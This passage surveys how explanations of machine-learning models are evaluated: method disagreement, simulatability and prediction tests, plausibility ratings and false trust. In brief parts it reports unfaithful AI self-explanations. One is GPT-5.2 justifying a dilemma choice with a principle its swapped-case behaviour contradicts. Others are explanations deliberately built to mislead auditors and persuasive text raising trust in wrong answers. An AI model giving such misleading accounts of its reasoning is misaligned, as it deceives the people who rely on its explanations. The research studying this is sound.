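Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said two methods disagreed if they gave different top features, ranked the top features differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. All but one thought the methods' scores could not be compared directly, because LIME reports the weights of a linear model and SHAP divides the output of the model being explained among the features.

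Methods can therefore be compared by their rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It can also measure run stability, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages it over all pairs of LIME runs.

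Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets:

| Data | What they found |
|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| Loan applicants, 20 features | Generally more disagreement than for the defendants |
| News sentences | For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same position |
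| Photographs, scored by region | LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

Random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement, because the study used sample sizes at which further samples barely changed the results. However, chance can make agreement look better than it is. For the defendants, the study compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

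Much of the disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things. In the earlier example of a linear model with weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5, gradients and SmoothGrad rank the first feature higher, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and gradients multiplied by the input rank the second higher. All four methods are correct. In their data on defendants and loan applicants, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within each of these pairs and strong disagreement between them.

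*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that methods are comparable before reporting a disagreement between them. The methods should explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way. The evaluator should also measure each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

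*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between methods to differences in how they treat interactions and correlations between features. One term in its example model is 3 × X₁ × X₂, where X₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that averages over X₂ gives X₁ an effect of zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out, while a method that keeps X₂ at its actual value gives X₁ the full 3 × X₁ × X₂. If the data are split by the value of X₂, both methods give 3 × X₁ where X₂ is 1 and −3 × X₁ where X₂ is −1. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. The drawback is that each region needs its own explanation, and too many regions would be hard to read.

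Disagreement can therefore reveal something about the model, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues cite the view that we should treat it as a source of insight. In the phishing email, the link scores 0 when it alone is removed and 0.80 when it alone is added, which suggests that some other feature can substitute for the link.

Explanations can vary with the choice of model as well as the choice of explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but not between different types such as tree-based and linear models. This need not be a fault in the explanations, since the models may reach their predictions differently. But it means that the reasons a loan applicant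 receives can depend on which type of model the lender chose.

### What practitioners do when methods conflict

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was offered, and gradients multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that one method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model.

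Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring something like faithfulness. The sample is small, but it gives no sign of an accepted procedure.

Agreement between methods is not a safe rule for trusting an explanation either, because methods that share a weakness can agree on a wrong answer. Developers can also train a model to produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes it one of the training goals. This agreement may be genuine if training has made the model simpler, but it is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

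Günther and colleagues note, citing earlier studies, that people who control a model or its explanations can deliberately produce explanations that don't match the model's behaviour. A misleading explanation may still be the same on every run and for similar inputs. Stability is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate when its supplier has something to hide, and an auditor needs to test the explanation against the model's outputs.

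## Simplicity and the ability to predict the model

One way to test an explanation is to have someone use it to predict the model's outputs. This works only if the person can understand the explanation, which researchers often judge by its size. They count the features with non-zero weights in an attribution, the rules in a list or the levels in a decision tree. A training procedure can minimise these counts directly, but only experiments with people can show whether smaller explanations are easier to use.

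### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested this for decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Participants read the rules of a supposed machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, which let them vary three kinds of complexity separately:

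- Size: there were 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each rule's conclusion.
- New concepts: the rules used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions. They either defined each combination once under a name or spelled it out wherever it applied.
- Repetition: each condition appeared in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places.

Lage and colleagues tested each kind of complexity in two experiments, one with meals and one with medicines. They recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments and analysed the answers of 367 people in total. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Participants had to work out what the system would recommend, check whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the verdict.

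New concepts slowed people down the most, adding around 20 seconds to an answer, while longer explanations added around 10. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, and repetition had no significant effect in either. People also took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when they spelled it out. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

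Counting the conditions in a rule doesn't measure the effort of looking up the terms it uses. Suppose an explanation of a phishing classifier defines "suspicious content" as a mismatched link or urgent wording, then gives the rule "Flag any email with suspicious content." The rule has only one condition, but the reader has to look up the definition to use it.

None of the three kinds of complexity significantly changed how many answers were correct. This is only weak evidence that complexity causes no errors, because participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, and those who struggled most with the practice questions had been excluded. People did, however, make more mistakes when asked whether a change would alter the verdict than when asked what the system would recommend. The same explanation can therefore be simple enough for one purpose and too hard for another.

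### Two kinds of prediction test

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two ways to measure simulatability directly. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then reasons about a changed input. In most experiments, the person predicts the model's output for the changed input.

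A reader who learns only that the mismatched link mattered most in the phishing email with all four features will expect the email to get through once the link is gone, but the classifier still flags it. A reader who learns that either a mismatched link or urgent wording is enough to get an email flagged will predict this correctly, and will also predict that removing both clears the email.

The experimenter has to compare how accurately people predict the classifier with and without the explanation, because accuracy with the explanation is not enough to judge it. Suppose the first reader concludes that the classifier flags an email if and only if it has a mismatched link. That belief gives the right answer for 12 of the 16 possible emails. But the classifier flags 12 of the 16, so someone who knows nothing about it and always answers "flagged" does equally well.

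### Which explanations help people predict

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared how well people predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. The new inputs came without explanations, which matters because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME's output, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability.

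In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for altered inputs, first without an explanation of its output for the original inputs, then with one. Hase and Bansal also balanced the data so that half of the alterations changed the model's prediction and the model was right on half of the inputs. Participants therefore could not succeed by giving the true answer for each input.

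The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted income from census records. The experiments compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME, with its five highest-weighted features.
- Anchor, which gives a condition that is usually enough for the prediction.
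- Prototype, which shows the most similar example the model has learned to compare inputs with.
- Decision boundary, which shows a series of edits that changes the prediction.
- Composite, which combines the other four.

Only two of the twenty comparisons showed a significant improvement, and we would expect about one significant result by chance alone. On census records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 ± 8.8 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations. On the counterfactual test, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 ± 8.6 points, from an average of about 63%. The margins of error are also wide enough that the other methods could have moderate benefits that these comparisons missed.

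One film review shows why an explanation can fail this test. The model classified the review as positive when it contained "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but as negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", "vibrant" replaced "rich" and "devoid" replaced "human". After seeing the explanations, only 7 of 13 participants predicted the change. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for the positive prediction, but participants couldn't infer from this what would happen without the word. LIME gave all the changed words weights too small to suggest that they mattered. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for a prediction from what is necessary for it.

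Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. These ratings did not predict whether participants would correctly guess the model's output for the altered input. Composite explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve participants' guesses. A small relationship is still possible, but the data do not support using ratings in place of a prediction test.

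### When people can see the whole model

A person can also try to predict a model's output from its formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

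The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom were not given a model. The rest guessed what their model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors in guessing its predictions. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made larger errors than people who saw no weights. The second experiment repeated both results with prices scaled down to typical US levels, although the researchers had not planned the comparison involving the eight-feature model.

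The weights of a linear model are a completely faithful account of how it works, but there may be too many of them for a person to use in predicting its output. Poor predictions therefore do not prove that an explanation is false, which is a good reason to measure simulatability separately from faithfulness.

Being able to predict a model did not help people notice its mistakes. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models valued a bathroom at $350,000, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared.

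Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why visible weights might have had this effect. The numbers may have distracted people from the unusual combination of rooms, or people who could guess the model's price may have stuck too closely to their guess. In the fourth experiment, people were not asked to guess the model's price, but those who saw the weights still corrected it less. Once a message pointed out the unusual combination, there was no significant difference between the groups. Both findings fit the distraction explanation better. The experiments tested lay people with one kind of model, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms without a message.

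### Planted hints

A language model's explanation of its own answer needs different tests from a list of weights. In a common test, the experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model answers B only when given the hint, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

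As with a backdoor planted in a classifier, the experimenter knows only one real cause of the answer, so an explanation could mention the professor and be wrong about everything else. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a method for training models to explain themselves, which gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

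A second weakness is that the test needs models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow them less and less, which leaves few cases to examine. If a model ignores hints, its explanations have no hint use to report, so the test provides no evidence about how the model explains its other answers.

### Normalised simulatability gain

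Mayne and colleagues propose a prediction test that does not depend on tricking the model. A second model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar question, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The score is

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

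If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A gain of 0 means they did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse. For the sixteen phishing emails, a predictor that always answers "flagged" has an accuracy of 0.75. The explanation "a mismatched link or urgent wording is enough" raises the accuracy to 1, a gain of 1. The belief that only the link matters leaves it at 0.75, a gain of 0.

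The questions came from seven datasets, including records of heart patients, employees and census respondents, and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. For six of the datasets, the researchers turned each record into a short description and paired it with a real record that differed in at most two features. Two heart patients might differ only in age. If the model diagnoses one and not the other, its explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age. Using real records avoids impossible combinations of features, such as medically inconsistent ones. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

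Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The table gives the results for one model from each family. In its last column, an explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading it.

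| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with them | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models. For the Qwen models, the short explanations addressed to the user helped predictors more than the full written reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the extra length may have made the useful parts harder to find.

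In one highly misleading case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again choosing to kill the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course.

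Some explanations in that column may not be at fault. The definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway. Models also sometimes answer the same question differently, and no explanation of a single answer can fully predict that variation. To measure its effect, Mayne and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew a model's most common answer. Its gain was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

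### Whether models know something special about themselves

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible discussion of a heart patient could remind the predictor which symptoms matter. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

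In all five families, the models' own explanations produced slightly larger gains than the replacements. The average gains were 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the replacements, a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points within each family. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the gain, since an outsider who knew only the question and the answer could produce most of it.

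Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the model to change its answer when it does not. Without explanations, they made this mistake in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 12% to 20% with explanations. A text that merely made the original answer sound firm could have some of this effect, even if its reasons were wrong.

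Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained the small models Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical data to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because the earlier study compared written explanations, while this one compared yes-or-no predictions after special training. Together, the studies suggest that any privileged self-knowledge is small or hard to draw out.

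### Whether models can stand in for people

Using models as predictors makes it possible to test thousands of explanations, but simulatability is supposed to measure what people can do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and models as predictors. Each yes-or-no question relied on general knowledge, such as whether all birds fly, and came with a follow-up, such as whether some birds fly. The task was to predict a language model's answer to the follow-up.

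When 28 people made the predictions, explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Feeling that one understands a model is therefore a poor measure of how well one can predict it. Some explanations led people away from a correct answer. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine the model's answer.

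The gains were far larger for model predictors, at about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison with people is not exact, because the models first classified whether an answer could be inferred, while people had to guess every time. On the questions that people answered, the model predictor's answers matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which is not much better than chance with two possible answers. A high score from a model predictor is therefore weak evidence that an explanation will help a person.

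The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each increase by the room for improvement gives normalised gains of 34% and 23%, so the two predictors still differ. However, the five predictors largely agreed on which models explained themselves better, so the scores are more reliable for ranking models than for stating how good their explanations are.

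### The choice of test inputs

The result of a prediction test also depends on which altered inputs the experimenter chooses. The reader who believes that only the mismatched link matters will always be right if every test email keeps its link, but always wrong if every one has urgent wording and no link.

An explanation is relevant only to altered inputs that are close to the original. Mayne and colleagues found that the gain from explanations fell as they allowed more features to differ. They also describe a case from earlier work in which a model generated the explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would mainly test the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. But very small changes may not test the combinations of features that a complex model depends on.

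The gain from explanations depends at least as much on the subject. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes records and 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues also tested questions about social stereotypes, written as short texts. The gain on these was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. Explanations also helped Hong and Roth's participants more on some kinds of follow-up question than on others, but each kind had 100 questions and the differences amounted to a few answers.

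Real conversations are less tidy than any of these datasets. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that searches them for unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function for random numbers. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. The model misstated the range of the results in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

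Each experiment supplies a prediction question, such as whether renaming the parameters would remove the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues used the results of many such investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. Their explanations of new cases helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained confident, specific claims that were wrong. This result is less favourable than the one from structured records, and it comes from material closer to ordinary use. However, the system selected puzzling behaviour, which is probably harder to explain than most.

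### Explanations that claim little

Experimenters can also choose test inputs to suit each explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, which tests agentic explanation systems. In these systems, a language model chooses explanation methods, runs them and writes up the results for the user, which can turn unreliable results into fluent, convincing text. The paper's own system, FAX, checks its draft before answering by splitting it into separate claims, changing the input in ways that should matter if a claim is true, and rerunning the model being explained. It then drops or rewrites the claims that fail.

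The models being explained were three players of Crafter, a computer game about survival and crafting. Training rewarded one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. If the draft explanation is that a player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the scene and check whether the player still makes the pickaxe.

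To score an explanation, another language model used it to make five predictions, each stating what the player would do after a change to the scene. The researchers made the changes and ran the player. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX's explanations were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When FAX reconsidered its draft without testing the claims, 18% were correct, so rewriting alone did not produce the improvement. FAX had an advantage because its checks, like the scoring, change the scene and run the player. The experiment also did not compare FAX with a system that made as many extra runs without using them to test particular claims.

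Since the predictions come from the explanation itself, an explanation that claims little makes the test easier to pass. For the phishing email, "Removing the logo would not clear this email" will pass every time but reveals almost nothing about the classifier. "A mismatched link or urgent wording is enough" is more likely to fail, but it is far more useful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a separate score for how informative each explanation is. FAX scored well, but the scores came from a language model that gave nearly all the written explanations high marks.

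Hase and Bansal, and Mayne and colleagues, avoid this problem by using the same test inputs for every explanation. An explanation that claims little then gets little credit, because it doesn't improve on the predictions people or models could make without it. Comparing against predictions made without an explanation also removes credit for general knowledge, which can raise scores considerably. Kim and colleagues ran a version of their test on familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model that wrote explanations without examining the classifier scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. Its general knowledge of the subjects was enough to guess what a typical classifier would do.

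## Plausibility to people

People can find an explanation plausible, or convincing, even if it doesn't help them predict the model's behavior. Readers usually can't see what the model did, so they judge the explanation by what they know about the subject.

An explanation can therefore convince people even though the model works another way. An analyst would readily accept "the bank's logo is a copy" as a reason for flagging an email, although the phishing classifier ignores logos. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had one language model answer exam problems and a second write arguments for the answers. The second model saw only the problem and the answer, not how the first had worked, but readers said in 83% of cases that its text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

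Conversely, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier looked absurd because the model really did rely on words such as "Posting".

### Overlap with what people mark

Researchers usually measure plausibility by checking whether an explanation puts the important features where people expect them, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). The ERASER datasets of DeYoung and colleagues come with text that annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Several scores compare these human rationales with the words an explanation picks out:

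intersection over union = words in both / words in either

precision = words in both / words in the explanation

recall = words in both / words the person marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks an eight-word phrase in an email, and an explanation highlights seven words, six of them inside the phrase. The intersection over union is 6/9, or 0.67, and ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match. Precision is 6/7, recall is 6/8, and F1 is 0.80. For an attribution, ERASER calculates precision and recall at every cut-off and takes the area under the resulting curve.

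Human rationales are an uneven standard. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average F1 was only 0.62. In some datasets, the original annotators marked enough text to justify the answer but not all the evidence, so an explanation could lose precision by highlighting evidence they left out. The e-SNLI instructions also let annotators mark words only in the second sentence if it neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, so an explanation that highlights the first sentence scores lower even if the model relied on that sentence.

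### Ratings

The other common measure is to ask people how convincing or reasonable an explanation is. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the result depends on the raters' expertise. An explanation that uses medical terms may convince a lay reader, while a doctor notices that its reasoning is wrong. People with the same expertise can also disagree, especially on subjective questions such as whether a post is hate speech. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend choosing raters with the relevant background and accepting several valid human explanations instead of one reference answer.

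Persuasive writing can also change what people find plausible. For *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions. Language models' arguments for an answer raised its average rating, and their arguments against it lowered the rating, even though the questions needed no special knowledge.

### How overlap penalises a faithful explanation

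Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used a linear classifier of handwritten digits to show that an exact explanation can score poorly on a test of plausibility. They multiplied each pixel's weight by its value, which gives an exact breakdown of the model's score. The pixel with the largest contribution always fell inside a box around the digit, for an overlap score of 100%. They then changed the weights on the top-left pixel so that it contributed most to the score for every digit. This raised all the scores equally, so the predictions and the accuracy of 79.51% did not change. The explanation was still exact, but the overlap score fell to 0%.

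However, the corner pixel never affects which digit the model chooses, so someone who asks why it chose 7 rather than 1 doesn't need to hear about it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) describe a case where an absurd feature does affect the decision. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square in the corner that was strongly associated with the type of garment. The classifiers learned to use the square. An explanation that marks the square is faithful, but it gets a poor overlap score because the reference rationale is the garment.

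Dembinsky and colleagues also tested making overlap a training goal. Some of their training methods penalised attribution outside the garment or rewarded attribution maps that matched its outline. The experiments used squares, backgrounds and colour casts as misleading cues. These methods increased the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the cues no longer indicated the class, accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher on average than without these methods. This estimate is generous because the researchers had picked the training settings that gave the highest accuracy on such images.

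Another method changed the training images, using the human rationale to also show the model the garment alone. It improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points but increased overlap less. The methods that most improved how the explanations looked were therefore not the ones that most corrected the model. A developer who reports only overlap could present a model as repaired when it still depends heavily on the square.

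### Whether plausibility should count

The argument against treating plausibility as evidence of quality is that annotators mark what they think should matter without examining the model. Wang and Wang conclude that a faithful explanation can score well on overlap with these annotations only if the model uses what people would use. But the explanation was often supposed to show whether the model does this.

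The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that words highlighted by annotators of hateful posts could serve as ground-truth explanations, but those words show only why a post is hateful, not why a model flagged it. Nauta and colleagues cite the view that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model rather than the explanation. This is a legitimate use of plausibility if the explanation is already known to be faithful.

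Rewarding plausibility may also encourage deception, a concern that *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) takes from earlier work. The paper proposes a scoring guide for written explanations that still lets evaluators mark an explanation down for implausible evidence. This is compatible with the concern because the guide does not try to measure whether an explanation is true.

The main reply is that an explanation is useless if nobody can understand it. A list of highlighted words may describe a classifier correctly and still leave the reader no better informed. This is a good reason to require that people can understand an explanation, but they don't have to find it convincing. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that people may understand an explanation but at first find it implausible, particularly if it challenges their beliefs.

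### Coherent stories and arbitrary words

It can be hard to make a faithful explanation understandable without also making it more persuasive than it deserves. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied this with fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes. The interviewees distrusted contradictions, sales talk and too much detail, and trusted plain wording and a mix of praise and criticism.

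The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and used the cues to give its reasons. In a second prompt, they asked it to turn the reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language. For comparison, they coloured the words that LRP identified as important to a separate classifier.

The 166 participants compared both kinds of explanation for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (narrative much better). They preferred the narratives on every question, with average scores of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort. In one review, the writer had bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The narrative identified the contradiction, while the highlighting only coloured individual words. In their comments, participants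 described the narratives as coherent and the highlighted words as seemingly arbitrary.

These ratings don't show which explanation was more faithful, and Naveed and colleagues did not measure that. The two explanations described different classifiers, and the prompt for the narratives was not designed to reproduce how ChatGPT had made its decision. Yet one of the three statements participants rated for the understandability score was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which they had no way to check.

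The highlighted words may have seemed arbitrary because the other classifier relied on patterns that mean little to people. Such patterns could still be useful to a classifier, since genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. If the classifier did rely on them, the highlighting gave an accurate impression of it. But the words could also have seemed arbitrary because the highlighting was poor, since LRP is not guaranteed to be faithful.

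The five ratings may also have measured little more than which explanation people liked. Scores for satisfaction, understandability, trust, persuasiveness and help with the decision had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with one another. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score.

Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation should match both the model's decision procedure and the evidence in the review, and that researchers should test for both. Some participants wanted the two formats combined, and one asked for short notes beside the highlights to explain why the words were relevant. These notes would make highlighting easier to understand, but they would need their own test of faithfulness, because a language model could easily invent a sensible reason for a word that mattered only because of a quirk in the training data.

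### Which explanations raised belief in wrong answers

In the fake-review study, ChatGPT classified all the reviews correctly, so the results could not show how a convincing explanation affects people when the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but would usually be unable to solve the problems themselves.

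Each participant judged the answers that the language model DeepSeek R1 had given to eight problems, half of them wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the rest came from a larger pool. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- Answer only.
- Full reasoning: the working that R1 wrote out before its answer.
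- Summary: a shorter version of this reasoning, written by another model.
- One-sided explanation: another model's argument that the answer was right.
- Two-sided explanation: another model's reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
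| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

Only the one-sided explanation raised belief in wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%. It was also the one people most often called helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. The two-sided explanation reduced belief in wrong answers to 46.9% and slightly increased belief in right ones. The full reasoning made people accept more right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted.

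Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, although they conclude that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation increased it. People who saw the full reasoning and people who saw the two-sided explanation both judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. Yet Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

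The differences are small for a study of this size. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four judgements. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. The study gives some reason to try two-sided explanations but does not show that one-sided ones do harm.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the full reasoning helpful, and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct 56% of the time when they called it helpful, and 67% when they called it unhelpful. People were therefore more likely to believe the answer when they felt they understood the reasoning, but they did not judge the answer more accurately. People gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

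More generally, explanations written to persuade can keep people's trust in wrong answers high.

### Judging self-explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models' self-explanations are highly plausible and of doubtful faithfulness, but may still be very useful. They propose judging them by actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. Part of their case is that present tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, because the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests fail:

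- The model assumption ties identical predictions to identical reasoning. But a language model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same prompt twice.
- The prediction assumption ties similar decisions on similar inputs to similar reasoning. But removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and so can asking it to explain itself.
- The linearity assumption justifies deleting the words that an explanation names. But a model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, and some continue to label a review as positive or negative after the experimenter has removed every word that expresses an opinion. Deletions can also produce unnatural text that makes the model refuse to answer.

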